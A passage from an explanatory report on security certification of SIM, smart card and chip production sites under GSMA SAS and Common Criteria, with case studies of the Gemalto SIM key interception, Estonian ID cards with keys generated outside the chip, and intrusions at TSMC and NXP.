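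An extension is much weaker evidence than a renewal audit, since it rests on about twelve hours of auditors' time instead of eight or ten person-days. It still has some value as evidence, because a site with an NC had to prove the repair before getting one, and auditors could insist on a further audit if they found a major change that the site hadn't reported. But on a video call, the site's employees decide where to point the camera. In hybrid audits, the GSMA normally left production and physical security for the on-site visit.

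The GSMA didn't plan to make these variations permanent, but parts of them remain. FS.05 still allows an extension for sites in the middle of major changes, which might otherwise have too little evidence to show at a renewal audit.

Remote auditing has also continued under SAS-SM. Monty, which prepares eSIM profiles, has its primary site in a London data centre and runs its network and security operations from Beirut. In a note on Monty's 2026 certificate, the GSMA says the auditors did the main audit remotely because of travel and entry restrictions. They visited only the data centre, where they assessed parts of the requirements on physical security and computer networks, along with those on keys. The certificate lists Beirut as a supporting site and a location for remote access, so people there can reach systems that the auditors inspected in London.

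Monty's current certificate runs to February 2027. Its previous one, GSMA's *Certificate* (2025), ran to February 2026, and the one before that to February 2025. Valid's current certificate runs to June 2028. The GSMA gives no reason for Monty's shorter periods, but it would make sense to look again sooner at a company whose main audit took place by video.

### The small print

The GSMA states at the bottom of its 2026 certificates for Monty, Valid and Kigen that the site met the requirements during the audit and demonstrated "an ability and intent to sustain compliance" until the certificate expires. The site is responsible for staying compliant.

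The GSMA adds that the certificate "cannot guarantee that the above organisation is invulnerable". The GSMA and the two auditing companies exclude all liability for losses from a security failure at the site, as far as the law allows. Trasna's 2025 certificate contains the same terms, with FML and ChaseWaterford in place of NCC Group and SRC.

In most cases, therefore, an operator whose keys leak from an accredited site can expect no compensation from the GSMA or the auditors. It would have to claim from its supplier under their contract. The operator should agree on liability with the supplier before it sends the first input file, because the supplier can cite a valid certificate as evidence that it took reasonable care.

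## Certifying a site under Common Criteria

The GSMA audits sites because of the secrets they handle, whereas Common Criteria certifies products and examines a site only because a product is developed or made there. A manufacturer states what its chip protects and how strong an attacker it should resist, a laboratory checks those claims, and a certification body issues the certificate. Someone could still steal the design or the keys during production, so the evaluators also have to examine the development and production sites.

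Evaluating a product can involve a lot of travel, because the product may depend on a dozen or more sites around the world. *Site Certification* (2007), Common Criteria guidance that the French authorities still applied in 2025, gives the example of a product under certification in Australia whose evaluators would have to travel around the world to see where it is made. Some sites, such as the workshops that make the masks for chip production, work for many developers and would otherwise receive one team of evaluators after another. With site certification, one team examines the site without reference to any particular product, and evaluators of later products reuse the result until it expires.

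### From the Site Security Target to a certified product

The site first defines its scope, which can be a whole company, one floor of a building or parts of several locations, as long as it covers at least one phase in the life of a product. It then writes a Site Security Target, which lists the threats, each with an attacker, an asset and a harmful action (one example in the Common Criteria guidance is a cleaner stealing source code). In the same document, the site states its security objectives, the requirements it claims to meet, and how it meets them. No standard profile prescribes the threats for a given type of site, although many companies could start from a template that Eurosmart, the European digital security industry's association, published in 2009.

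A laboratory approved by the certification body checks that the Target is complete and consistent, then evaluates the site against it. Since there may be no product to examine, the evaluators concentrate on processes. For example, they check whether a procedure ensures that every chip gets the right label, rather than checking the label on a particular chip. They can use records from earlier products as evidence, and they visit the site to see whether staff follow the procedures.

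A site that fails can fix the problem, rewrite its Target or change its boundary. It could leave out a weak workshop and get a certificate for the rest, and a buyer would see only the final boundary. SAS-UP makes this harder because the GSMA defines the activities a site can put on its certificate.

If the evaluation succeeds, the certification body, usually a government agency, issues the certificate. The body need not belong to the country where the site is. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has certified two sites in China for Giesecke+Devrient (G+D), a German maker of bank cards and SIMs: a card factory in Huangshi and a software centre in Beijing. Spain's certification body certified G+D's factory in Nanchang, also in China, according to the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025), the Spanish official gazette. In November 2025, ANSSI (2025) also signed a certification report for two chip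 factories that Hua Hong runs in Wuxi.

The certificate becomes useful when a developer names the site in a product evaluation. The product's evaluators then have to answer several questions:

1. Is the certificate still valid? If it has expired, the site needs a re-evaluation. If the site has only made minor changes, the certification body may be able to update the certificate through a simpler maintenance procedure.
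2. Does it cover everything the product needs from this site? If not, the evaluators can examine the missing part for this product alone, or the site can have it certified for later use.
3. Did the site prepare for a strong enough attacker? If the product has to resist attackers with high attack potential, a site that planned only for weaker ones doesn't qualify, even if its certificate is otherwise in order.
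4. Do the sites fit together? One site may rely on protection that the next one doesn't provide.

Common Criteria calls combining sites "splicing" and treats it as the most crucial point in the procedure, because several secure sites don't automatically make a secure production chain. Suppose one factory ships chips in plain boxes because it expects the chips to be locked, while the next factory expects to receive unlocked chips in sealed boxes. Both sites could follow their own Targets and the chips would still travel unprotected.

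### Reading the components on a certificate

A Common Criteria site certificate lists the requirements as codes. All of them begin with ALC, the class of requirements for a product's life cycle. Bundesdruckerei, which makes German passports and identity cards, has six for its site in Berlin, as shown in BSI's *Bundesdruckerei (bdr) manufacturing site* (2024), the entry for certificate BSI-DSZ-CC-S-0273-2024. (BSI is Germany's Federal Office for Information Security.)

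| Component | What the evaluators examine | An example of what they might check at a card factory |
|---|---|---|
| ALC_CMC.4 | How the site identifies items and controls changes to them | Whether only authorized staff can change the settings for a product |
| ALC_CMS.5 | Which items the site has to keep under this control | Whether the list includes production tools and reports of security flaws |
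| ALC_DVS.2 | Physical, personnel, procedural and IT security, and whether it is sufficient | Whether guards would reach the vault before a burglar got in |
| ALC_LCD.1 | The process for making and maintaining the product | Whether the site has defined its part of the process and who controls it |
| ALC_DEL.1 | Delivery to the customer | Whether a customer could tell that someone had opened a box |
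| ALC_TAT.2 | Development tools and techniques | Whether programmers use well-defined languages and record their tool settings |

The number at the end of a component's name is its level within its family of requirements, so ALC_DVS.2 is stricter than ALC_DVS.1 but cannot be compared with ALC_CMS.5. Bundesdruckerei's six components are the life-cycle requirements for EAL5, the fifth of the seven Common Criteria assurance levels, except that ALC_DVS.2 replaces the usual ALC_DVS.1.

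Every site needs the CMC, CMS and DVS families, and whether it needs the others depends on the work it does. In its Site Security Target for the Beijing software centre, Giesecke+Devrient (2025) leaves out ALC_DEL because the centre delivers nothing to outside customers. It leaves out ALC_TAT because the tools differ from product to product, so product evaluators have to check them anyway. A missing component therefore does not necessarily indicate a weakness, but somebody has to cover it if the product requires it.

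Bundesdruckerei's previous certificate lists the same components and laboratory. According to BSI's *Bundesdruckerei GmbH manufacturing site for ePassport, eCover, card, RP card, -inlay* (2022), that certificate, S-0208, ran from 23 June 2022 to 20 July 2024. BSI issued its replacement, S-0273, on 19 July 2024, so there was no gap between the two. S-0273 expired on 5 September 2026, and anyone who wants to rely on the site now would need to see a later certificate.

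The first certificate lasted two years and about four weeks, the second two years and about seven weeks. The end date of a site certificate may depend on when the evaluators visited. ANSSI certified G+D's Huangshi and Beijing sites on the same day, 27 May 2025, but the certificates expire four days apart, on 1 October 2027 for Huangshi (ANSSI, *Giesecke+Devrient (China) Technologies Co., Ltd. Huangshi Branch*, 2025) and 27 September 2027 for Beijing (ANSSI, *Giesecke+Devrient Development Center China*, 2025). The Huangshi report states that the audit is also valid until 1 October 2027. The evidence may therefore be several months older than the certificate, and a careful buyer should ask when the visit took place.

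BSI describes Bundesdruckerei's site as a place for producing passports, cards and inlays. It doesn't mention writing the holder's data into them, so a customer who cares about that step has to look for it in the Site Security Target.

### The card factory in Huangshi

Giesecke+Devrient (2025) published a shortened version of the Site Security Target for Huangshi. The site makes card bodies, puts chip modules into them, connects antennas and stores the cards in vaults. It can also initialize cards, which here means loading a flash image with the operating system onto the chip. The factory needs cryptographic keys to authenticate itself to the chip and load the image securely.

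The certification's scope ends just before personalization. G+D includes phases 4 and 5 of the life cycle in a standard protection profile for security chips, and phase 5 ends with shipment to the personalization line. ANSSI's certificate therefore does not cover how the next site handles each cardholder's keys. Many SIM buyers would care most about that step, which SAS-UP covers.

The site has vaults, production areas and a server room inside a guarded fence. Some of its security work takes place in Munich, where G+D's headquarters provides IT services and hosts the databases that track product versions. G+D lists these outside services in a separate, unpublished document.

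The company considers seven threats:

| Threat | Who or what causes it | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Smart theft | A burglar with ordinary tools who has studied the site and may wear its work clothes | Access zones, guards and alarms |
| Rugged theft | An experienced thief with special equipment, possibly hired | Access zones, guards and alarms |
| Network attack | A skilled hacker, possibly paid | Firewalls, separate networks and updates |
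| Accidental change | An employee who mixes up batches or customers | Unique identification and controlled production settings |
| Unauthorized staff | An employee or contractor who gets access without permission | Limits on access to rooms and systems |
| Staff collusion | An outsider who bribes or blackmails employees | Staff vetting, internal audits, encrypted transfers and control of scrap |
| Attack on transport | Someone who intercepts products or data | Sealed boxes, encryption and tracking |

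The measures against burglars follow the same principle as the GSMA's rules: guards must arrive before the intruder gets through.

The list is weaker on insiders. It covers people who lack permission and people whom an outsider has corrupted. An authorized employee who decides on their own to copy a key, like the insider Handschuh and colleagues described, doesn't quite fit either. G+D relies partly on vetting people before it hires them to prevent collusion, and vetting has the same limits here as at a SIM factory.

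The site has a better defence against collusion than the measures G+D lists against it. At least two employees must take part whenever someone assembles a key in readable form or uses it, and the key may be used only in an HSM or a similar device. G+D presents these rules as a way to comply with a policy on production, so a reader who looked only at the measures listed against collusion would miss them.

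The assumptions deserve as much attention as the measures, because they are the conditions that somebody else has to meet. ANSSI tells users of the site to make sure that they do. These four matter most for keys and chips:

| What Giesecke+Devrient assumes | What a product's evaluators should find out |
|---|---|
| The client supplies correct production data and protects it where necessary | How the client creates the data and sends it to Huangshi |
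| The chips' self-protection is fully working during production | Whether the protection is already active when the chips arrive |
| If another site destroys the scrap, it does so securely | Where the scrap goes and who has examined that site |
| Other G+D sites that provide services for certified products have Common Criteria certificates | Which services come from elsewhere and when those certificates expire |

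Because a locked chip is assumed to protect itself, the site can guard it less strictly than an unlocked one. If the chip has an undiscovered flaw, that assumption is wrong even if nobody at the factory has made a mistake.

G+D removed several passages from the public version, including the detailed justification for the threats and the explanation of how access zones protect the building. It is reasonable to withhold details that could help burglars, but without them an outside reader can see what the site claims and still be unable to judge whether the measures are strong enough. Product evaluators can use a fuller document, the Site Technical Audit Report (STAR), which the laboratory wrote for Huangshi so that others could reuse its results.

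### Present or sufficient

Under both ALC_DVS.1 and ALC_DVS.2, the site documents its security measures and the evaluators check that staff apply them. The main difference is that ALC_DVS.2 also requires the site itself to justify why these measures give enough protection.

For the storeroom whose wall withstands tools for eight minutes, ALC_DVS.1 requires the site to describe the wall, the alarm and the guards. The evaluators confirm that these exist and decide whether they are adequate. ALC_DVS.2 also requires the site to show why eight minutes is enough, for example with records of drills in which guards arrived within six. If the company later moves the guards to another building, it can check whether that written argument still holds.

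Security measures are harder to justify for a site certificate because the products the site will handle aren't known in advance. Common Criteria therefore allows a site to justify different combinations of measures for different products. A card factory might justify one set for chips that are still unlocked and a lighter set for chips that protect themselves.

Where the requirement is to justify that the controls provide enough protection, Giesecke+Devrient's Huangshi Target oddly adds "or at least are followed" during development and maintenance. Read literally, this means a site could pass by faithfully following weak controls, which would defeat the purpose of ALC_DVS.2. The wording may only be a clumsy merger of two requirements from an older edition of Common Criteria, one to follow the measures and one to justify them. ANSSI confirmed that the site meets ALC_DVS.2, but a product evaluator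 would do well to check the unpublished documents for the actual justification.

The general evaluation method doesn't specify how much security is enough, so two laboratories could judge the same fence differently. European certification bodies, working with laboratories and chip companies, agreed on a common minimum in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023). The requirements cover assets, staff, buildings, operations, access to computers, software, incidents and business continuity, and they assume an attacker with high attack potential.

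Each control has a mandatory objective and mandatory policies, followed by the security measures that evaluators expect. A site may change or omit a measure only if it justifies doing so and proves that it still reaches the required level of security. It can also leave out a whole control that doesn't apply to its work, but it must justify that too. A certificate under ISO 27001, the general standard for managing information security, is neither necessary nor sufficient.

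Some equipment, such as HSMs, relies on a protective housing around ordinary components. Evaluators have to visit the places where the maker develops this equipment, assembles it and loads its first keys, but not every factory that makes a resistor or memory chip for it. The Joint Interpretation Library thus treats key loading as security-critical even when it happens outside the chip factory.

### Stricter or looser than the GSMA

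Neither set of rules is stricter throughout. The following comparison uses the European minimum requirements, the public Target for Huangshi and version 9.1 of the GSMA's FS.18:

| Subject | Common Criteria | GSMA | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a different measure from the expected one | The site must justify it and prove that security is still sufficient | The site may do so if it achieves the objective to an acceptable level | Common Criteria |
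| Strength of the attacker | High attack potential | Depends more on the site's own risk assessment | Common Criteria |
| Scope | The site draws its own boundary | The site chooses from activities that the GSMA defines | GSMA |
| Counting products at a handover | At Huangshi, automatic control, two employees or both | Two people at the start of personalization | GSMA |
| Rejects | Huangshi may ship them elsewhere for destruction | Should never leave the site intact | GSMA |
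| Equipment for keys | At Huangshi, an HSM or a similar device, such as a smart card | An HSM certified to FIPS 140-2 level 3 for keys that protect Class 1 data | GSMA |

ANSSI found that Huangshi meets all the minimum requirements, so those requirements evidently allow the practices in the last three rows. The comparison is a little unfair to Huangshi because the factory ships its cards before personalization. Its rejects contain no cardholder's keys, while a reject from a SIM card factory may be a working duplicate. The unpublished version of the Target may also set tighter rules than the public one.

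The GSMA covers keys in more detail than the Common Criteria site requirements do. FS.18 has a whole chapter on keys and certificates, while *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023), the edition that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published for use under EU law, covers cryptographic controls in less than a page. A personalization site that prepared only for Common Criteria might justify its walls and alarms well but lack the records of custodians and key ceremonies that a SAS-UP auditor wants to see. A site coming from SAS-UP would probably have those records but need to spend more time justifying its measures in writing.

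Some of the same people may judge both sets of controls. SRC, the German laboratory that evaluated Bundesdruckerei for both certificates, is also one of the two companies that audit SAS-SM sites for the GSMA. A site that uses SRC for both might not have to explain everything twice. But if SRC overlooks a weakness in one assessment, it may overlook it in the other too, so the two certificates don't give a buyer two fully independent opinions.

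The GSMA chooses and pays its auditors, whereas under Common Criteria the sponsor of the evaluation normally hires the laboratory. For Huangshi, the sponsor was the local G+D company itself. The certification body's review is meant to stop a laboratory from being too lenient with its client.

### Recognition abroad and the EUCC

Certification bodies in many countries recognize each other's product certificates. For smart cards and similar devices, ANSSI says this recognition extends up to EAL7 among the members of SOG-IS, the older European agreement, and up to EAL2 under the worldwide Common Criteria arrangement. These limits apply to the finished product. ANSSI leaves the field for recognition agreements blank in its entry for the Huangshi site.

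BSI's *Site certification* states that the international arrangements don't automatically cover site certificates, although they support reusing site results in a product evaluation. The certification body responsible for the product decides case by case whether to accept them. A chip maker that wants to use Huangshi for a product being certified in Germany therefore needs BSI to accept the French results, and should ask before committing to the factory.

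Many companies seem to think site certification is worth the effort. Between January and April 2025, BSI certified sites of the chip makers TSMC, UMC and Samsung and the packaging company Amkor, among others. Factories that make only identical blank chips are also eligible, although SAS-UP excludes them.

The European Union is replacing certification under SOG-IS with the EUCC, its own scheme based on Common Criteria. ENISA carried the minimum requirements over from version 3.0 of the SOG-IS document, so sites don't have to start again. EU governments' representatives and the European Commission approved the EUCC edition in October 2023, and it is compulsory for smart cards and similar devices. In December 2023, the Joint Interpretation Library issued version 3.1 of the SOG-IS document, which refers to the 2022 edition of Common Criteria, but labelled it for "trial use" and as guidance for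 site certification. A site should therefore ask its certification body which edition the evaluators will apply.

By 2026, the old and new frameworks overlapped. ANSSI's certificate for Huangshi, which refers to SOG-IS, was still valid for more than another year. TrustCB's *Site certification* describes the Dutch certification company's scheme, which builds on the SOG-IS framework but covers sites for both Common Criteria and EUCC products, including sites that do secure personalization. TrustCB says that public and private schemes will recognize its audit reports as reusable. This promise is broader than BSI's, and TrustCB sells the certificates, so a site should confirm with the body that will certify the product that it will accept the reports.

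The product standards are changing too. In March, Eurosmart (2026) announced a new version of the protection profile for security chips, updated for the 2022 edition of Common Criteria. Its members are already preparing another version to take account of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. G+D took the life-cycle phases for Huangshi from the 2014 version of the profile. Evaluators who use the Huangshi certificate with the new profile should check that phases 4 and 5 still refer to the same work.

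## Intrusions and broken rules at SIM, card and chip makers

The two best-documented failures at these manufacturers both involve Gemalto, which Thales bought in 2019. Gemalto made about two billion SIM cards a year and supplied some 450 mobile operators, and British and American spies targeted it in 2010 and 2011. It also supplied Estonian identity cards whose private keys were generated outside the chip, although the state's contract prohibited this. The chip makers TSMC and NXP have also had serious security incidents on their networks, but much less is public about them.

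### Subscriber keys taken on the way to the operator

In February 2015, The Intercept (2015) published secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described a joint effort by the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, to obtain the subscriber keys (Ki) in SIM cards. Spies who have a card's Ki can decrypt calls they intercept over the air, without asking the operator or leaving a trace on its network. They can also decrypt calls they recorded before they had the key, because a SIM normally keeps the same Ki for life.

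The agencies intercepted many of the keys in files that card makers and operators sent each other. According to *PCS Harvesting at Scale*, an internal GCHQ report from April 2010, companies often sent these files by email or file transfer with encryption that GCHQ could break, and occasionally with none. In a three-month trial, GCHQ searched intercepted traffic automatically and found keys for operators in Afghanistan, Iceland, India, Iran, Serbia, Somalia, Tajikistan and Yemen. It collected nearly 8,000 keys in one two-week period and 85,000 in another. The Intercept puts the total for those three months in the millions. If that is right, most of the keys must have come from other operations.

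The evidence for a break-in at Gemalto itself is weaker. On one slide, GCHQ claimed to have planted malware on several of the company's computers and added, "we believe we have their entire network". The agency also read employees' emails to find people with access to the systems that generate keys. In 2011 it was trying to gain access to Gemalto's French headquarters and, through staff in Poland, one or more personalization centres. An internal page from that May listed more than a dozen Gemalto facilities as targets. GCHQ was preparing similar operations against Giesecke+Devrient, Gemalto's German competitor.

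These documents show what GCHQ wanted and what some of its staff believed they had achieved, but not that anyone copied keys from inside a personalization site.

### Gemalto's account of the damage

Gemalto (2015) published its findings six days after the story appeared. It said that an operation by the two agencies had "probably happened" and described two sophisticated intrusions that its staff had noticed at the time. In June 2010, somebody tried to spy on the office network at a French site. The following month, somebody sent an operator fake Gemalto emails with malicious attachments. The company warned the operator and notified the authorities, but couldn't identify the attackers. It also detected several attempts to get into the computers of employees who dealt with customers.

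According to Gemalto, the attackers reached only its office networks, which held no SIM keys. The company said it found no breach in the systems that made SIMs, bank cards or passports, and that those systems were not connected to outside networks. It concluded that the attacks could not have led to a "massive theft" of keys.

Security specialists doubted that six days were enough to establish this. Ronald Prins, co-founder of the Dutch security firm Fox-IT, said in The Intercept's *Gemalto Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2015) that nobody could do a true forensic investigation of such a complex environment in that time. Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union thought Gemalto had merely asked its security team which attacks it had detected. Gemalto said it had relied on the published documents and its monitoring tools' records of past attacks. Those records would not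 include a breach that the tools had missed, so they can't rule one out.

In its defence, Gemalto also pointed out that SIM suppliers accounted for only 38 of 1,719 entries in one of GCHQ's tables, or about 2%, and said this was because they used strong encryption. But the table counts how often addresses belonging to each type of organization appeared alongside key data, not how many keys each lost, and a single message could contain several hundred thousand keys. GCHQ mentioned strong encryption among SIM suppliers only as a possible explanation, and suggested checking whether its own list of targets was out of date.

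Other objections are stronger. Gemalto had never sold SIMs to four of the twelve operators in the documents, including the Somali one that lost 300,000 keys. The documents also listed Gemalto personalization centres in Japan, Colombia and Italy, where the company said it had none at the time. GCHQ's knowledge of the company was therefore imperfect, and many of the stolen keys must have come from other suppliers.

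The sharpest technical dispute was about newer networks. Gemalto said that stolen keys would only help to spy on 2G calls, and that a thief with the keys of a 3G or 4G card couldn't connect to the network. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told The Intercept that no encryption survives the theft of its keys. An eavesdropper doesn't need to connect to anything. In simplified form, the card and the network calculate the key for each session like this:

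session key = *f*(Ki, random number, operator's own values)

The eavesdropper can record the random number because it travels over the air. Someone who also has the Ki lacks only the operator's own values and, if the operator uses a private algorithm, perhaps the details of the function. Green concluded that Gemalto either believed nobody could have stolen the additional keys, or was assuming that two of the world's best-funded intelligence agencies couldn't work out secret algorithms. Neither assumption is safe when the attackers were already collecting keys in bulk.

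### The customers who did without encryption

Strong encryption of the files should have stopped the interception, and the GSMA now recommends three layers of it. GCHQ's results suggest, but don't prove, that encryption helped. Its automated search found nothing on Pakistani networks, although they were priority targets, and the agency thought they might have changed to more secure transfers. Gemalto confirmed that it had been using its secure exchange process with Pakistani operators at the time. However, GCHQ already had a store of keys from two operators in Pakistan.

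Gemalto said that the secure transfer process was standard by 2010 and that files would go out without it only in "exceptional circumstances". It didn't say how many exceptions it had made, or for which customers. Across the industry, some operators and suppliers had chosen not to use secure transfers at all.

A GSMA audit could easily miss exceptions of this kind, because the site chooses which customer's configuration the auditors see in their test order.

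It is not clear which certificates Gemalto's sites held in 2010 and 2011. In its reply, the company said that private and public organizations regularly audited and certified its security, but it did not name a scheme or a site. The GSMA's public list allows a reasonable guess because its first-certified dates stay the same when a site changes owner. A former Gemalto site that now belongs to Thales and has a date before 2010 was probably accredited during the operation, apart from any short gaps.

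Even a valid certificate would have covered only part of what the spies attacked. They targeted the office computers and the private accounts of people who dealt with customers. Gemalto said its production network stayed secure, but the keys had to leave that network to reach the operators, and from then on only encryption protected them.

Mobile operators also held copies of the keys, and accrediting the card factory could not protect those copies. According to The Intercept, GCHQ got into the authentication servers of several mobile networks, and in 2013 Australia's signals intelligence agency stole about 1.8 million keys from an Indonesian operator.

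Gemalto found out about the operation when journalists asked it for comment, about five years after the interceptions. A site with a two-year certificate would have had at least two audits in that time. After the story, a fall in Gemalto's share price at one point cut the company's value by half a billion dollars. The Intercept reported that Gemalto's chief executive, Olivier Piou, ruled out legal action against the agencies because the findings would be hard to prove in court. Deutsche Telekom changed the encryption algorithms on its Gemalto cards. China Mobile and the Australian privacy commissioner opened investigations, and members of the Dutch parliament questioned their government.

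### Estonian identity cards with keys from outside the chip

An Estonian identity card contains private keys that let its holder log in to public services, sign contracts and vote online. The state's contract required each card to generate its own keys, so that no copy would exist outside the card.

The breach came to light when Arnis Parsovs, a researcher at the University of Tartu, found two cards with matching public keys in the public repository of Estonian card certificates. Chips that generate keys properly will practically never produce the same key twice. Parsovs told the state's information system authority, RIA, in February 2017. RIA did not accept his claim on his word alone, and that summer it had to deal with a different flaw, weak keys from certified chips. It later asked the Estonian company Cybernetica to check what he had found.

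Cybernetica's experts used the fact that different chips and programs choose their random numbers in slightly different ways, which leaves patterns in the public keys. One key proves little, but a large group can prove a lot. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a quarter of the keys a chip generates have a certain feature, while another program's keys always have it. If 20 keys in a row have the feature, the chance that the chip made them all is

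0.25²⁰ ≈ 1 in a trillion

In this way, Cybernetica and the university found that the keys of 74,581 cards had come from outside the chip, according to Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional*. Arne Ansper of Cybernetica called the chance that the cards had generated them "microscopic". (One early news report gave a figure of more than 700,000 cards, which is probably a slip.)

Parsovs (2020), in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, described the consequences. In several cases, the manufacturer had put the same private key into cards belonging to different people, who could then impersonate each other. He also found a separate error in which damaged public keys had got into certificates. In the RSA system that these cards used, the public key contains a number that is the product of two large primes, and whoever can find the primes can calculate the private key. A damaged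 number is usually no longer the product of two large primes. A toy example shows the effect of changing one bit:

3233 = 53 × 61, but 3235 = 5 × 647

The 5 is much easier to find than the 53. With real keys of several hundred digits, damage can make an impossible calculation feasible. In one case, the error made it possible to recover the full private key.

### A shortcut at the service counter

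The affected cards were issued before October 2014 and later renewed with the manufacturer's software at Police and Border Guard Board service points, according to the official notice, ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*. People waited at the counter while their cards were renewed. A chip may need several minutes or more to generate its keys, whereas a computer can do so quickly, and Ansper thought the manufacturer had probably wanted to save time. The police later audited their service and found they had not known that the machines were generating keys outside the chips.

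Gemalto denied breaking the rules. Its Estonian business had earlier been called Trüb Baltic, so the practice may have started under that name.

Postimees doesn't mention a site certificate, and it is unclear whether the manufacturer held one that covered this work. A certificate for its factory would probably not have covered a police counter. The case shows that a sensitive step can move out of the audited building without anyone treating the new location as a personalization site.

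A GSMA auditor might not have objected to the generation of keys outside the chip alone. SAS-UP allows this for eUICCs if the site protects the keys with HSMs, encryption and secure deletion. The Estonian contract instead relied on the chip to generate the keys, so a police office had no reason to have those protections. An auditor who checks only the scheme's catalogue can therefore miss a breach of a particular customer's contract, and should also read what the contract says about where keys are generated.

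Three fairly simple controls could have caught the problem:

- **Checking the software.** If the police had commissioned an independent review of the renewal software, as FS.18 requires for data-generation software, the reviewer could have seen where it generated the keys.
- **Searching for duplicates.** A computer can look for repeated public keys among all the certificates in minutes. The state had the data long before Parsovs did this.
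- **Testing each finished card.** If the card signs a random number, and the signature doesn't match the public key in its certificate, the certificate is damaged or belongs to another card.

The last test wouldn't have revealed the shared keys, since both cards would have passed it.

In May 2018 the authorities told the public and gave people two weeks to replace their cards before revoking the certificates. About 12,500 of the affected cards were still in use. The rest, roughly five out of six, had gone out of circulation before their holders could learn of the fault. The police had no sign that anyone had misused a key. Ansper said he didn't know whether an investigation could establish if somebody had stolen one. The statistics can show that a key was generated outside the chip, but not whether a copy survived.

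### A claim for €152 million

In September 2018 the police sued Gemalto for a contractual penalty of €152 million, as ERR News' *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto* relates. That is about €2,040 for each affected card:

152,000,000 ÷ 74,581 ≈ 2,038

The penalty was nearly four times the value of the next five-year contract for all of Estonia's identity cards, which was worth about €40 million. Gemalto said it had not breached its obligations and regretted that the police had broken off talks on an out-of-court settlement. It later announced a court claim of its own, but the two sides eventually settled.

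Gemalto's loss of its Estonian business should not be attributed to the off-chip keys. The state signed the contract with Gemalto's successor, now called Idemia, in April 2017, according to ERR News' *Supreme Court rejects appeal of ID-card producer regarding public tender*. That was two months after Parsovs had informed RIA about the keys, but more than a year before the public knew. Gemalto's owner, Thales, has since returned as the supplier of Estonia's newest identity cards under an eight-year agreement that includes personalization, Biometric Update's *Thales develops upgradeable eID for Estonia* reported in June 2026.

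The size of the claim still matters to anyone drafting a supply contract. The GSMA and its auditors exclude liability if an accredited site fails. Estonia had a written rule about where keys must come from and could demand a penalty for breaking it, even without evidence that anyone had stolen a key.

### Malware in TSMC's factories

On 3 August 2018, malware spread through several of TSMC's factories in Taiwan and stopped chipmaking machines. The company blamed a mistake made while installing software for a new machine. The malware spread when that machine was connected to the network. It was a variant of WannaCry, which had spread worldwide in May 2017. TSMC took about three days to get its machines running again. It said that no confidential information had been compromised.

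The obvious missing control was a scan of the new machine before it joined the network, which the GSMA also expects of personalization sites. Microsoft had published a fix for the underlying flaw in March 2017, about seventeen months earlier, and FS.18 suggests applying such fixes within about 30 days. The malware also spread between factories in different cities, so their networks can't have been well isolated from each other.

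It is unclear which of the affected factories had a Common Criteria site certificate at the time. After the incident, TSMC helped develop SEMI E187, an industry standard for the security of new factory equipment. BSI certified TSMC sites in early 2025, so the incident did not keep the company out of the scheme.

If an outbreak like this hit a personalization site, any theft of keys would be harder to detect than the lost production. WannaCry encrypts files, so staff notice it. Malware that reached a key-loading machine in the same way but didn't disrupt it might have copied keys for months without being noticed.

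### More than two years inside NXP

The Dutch company NXP designs chips for products including bank cards, passports and phones. In November 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that Chimera, a hacking group that researchers link to China, had been in NXP's network from late 2017 until early 2020. The intruders had entered through employees' accounts and taken chip designs and email. NXP discovered them only after an investigation into an attack on the Dutch airline Transavia had led to NXP's network. NXP told the newspaper that it had suffered no material damage.

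NRC described a theft of designs, and there is no public evidence that the group obtained customers' keys. But a stolen design can help an attacker look for weaknesses in a chip meant to protect keys. European certification bodies expect development sites to withstand attackers with high attack potential. This group surely had that potential, since it stayed hidden for more than two years.

NXP's Hamburg site had SAS-UP accreditation by 2024, but it is unclear which sites were certified during the intrusion or whether the hackers reached any of them. The controls that should have stopped the group, or at least shortened the intrusion, are stronger logins, separate networks for design data and regular independent log reviews. NXP reportedly improved its monitoring and tightened its data access rules afterwards.

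### Do failing sites lose their certificates?

There appears to be no published case of the GSMA or a Common Criteria body withdrawing or suspending a site certificate because of an intrusion or theft. Such a case could have gone unreported, because a site that loses its certificate can simply disappear from the GSMA's public list of accredited sites. An outsider comparing two editions of the list would find it hard to tell a withdrawal from an expired certificate, a closed factory or an owner who no longer wanted to pay for audits.

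Common Criteria site certificates have the same problem. They last only about two years, so a certification body with doubts about a site can wait for its certificate to expire and then refuse to issue another.

The bodies also have reasons to avoid a public withdrawal. The GSMA may withdraw every certificate that depends on a failed supporting site, and operators would have to find another supplier at short notice. Auditors can instead put pressure on a site by issuing a certificate for a shorter period, so buyers have reason to ask a supplier why its certificate runs for one year instead of two.

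### Four cases and an unknown total

In none of the four cases did a routine site audit uncover the problem, as far as is publicly known:

| Case | Who or what revealed it | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| Gemalto and the spies | Snowden's documents | About five years after GCHQ's interception trial |
| Estonian identity cards | A researcher reading public certificates | More than three years |
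| TSMC | Machines that stopped working | Days |
| NXP | An investigation at another victim, then journalists | About six years from the first intrusion |

All the cases except the TSMC outbreak were discovered by luck. Two might still be unknown if Snowden had not leaked his documents and Estonia had not made its certificates public.

Audit findings would fill part of the gap, but they are confidential. The GSMA doesn't give its reports to customers, and Common Criteria sites publish only shortened versions of their Site Security Targets. A site may have to notify affected companies of an incident, but those companies needn't tell anyone else. Even in Estonia, where the state ran the card scheme and the press followed it closely, nobody had a full list of what had gone wrong. Parsovs assembled one for his doctoral thesis from hundreds of news articles and information the parties gave him,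 according to the University of Tartu.

The published cases are therefore a lower bound. If a share *p* of all serious failures becomes public, the true number is roughly

total ≈ published cases ÷ *p*

Four published cases would mean eight failures if half of all failures become public, and 400 if only one in a hundred does. Nobody knows this share, *p*, but it is probably lowest for key copying, which doesn't stop any machines or change the number of chips.

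It is just as hard to measure how many breaches accreditation has prevented. That would require comparing failure rates at accredited sites and similar unaccredited sites, and neither rate is public. A simple comparison would also mislead, because large suppliers are both more likely to seek accreditation and more attractive to attack. The spies probably chose Gemalto because it served hundreds of operators. GCHQ's failure to find Pakistani keys is the closest thing on record to a prevented breach, and the public knows about it only because someone leaked GCHQ's own report.

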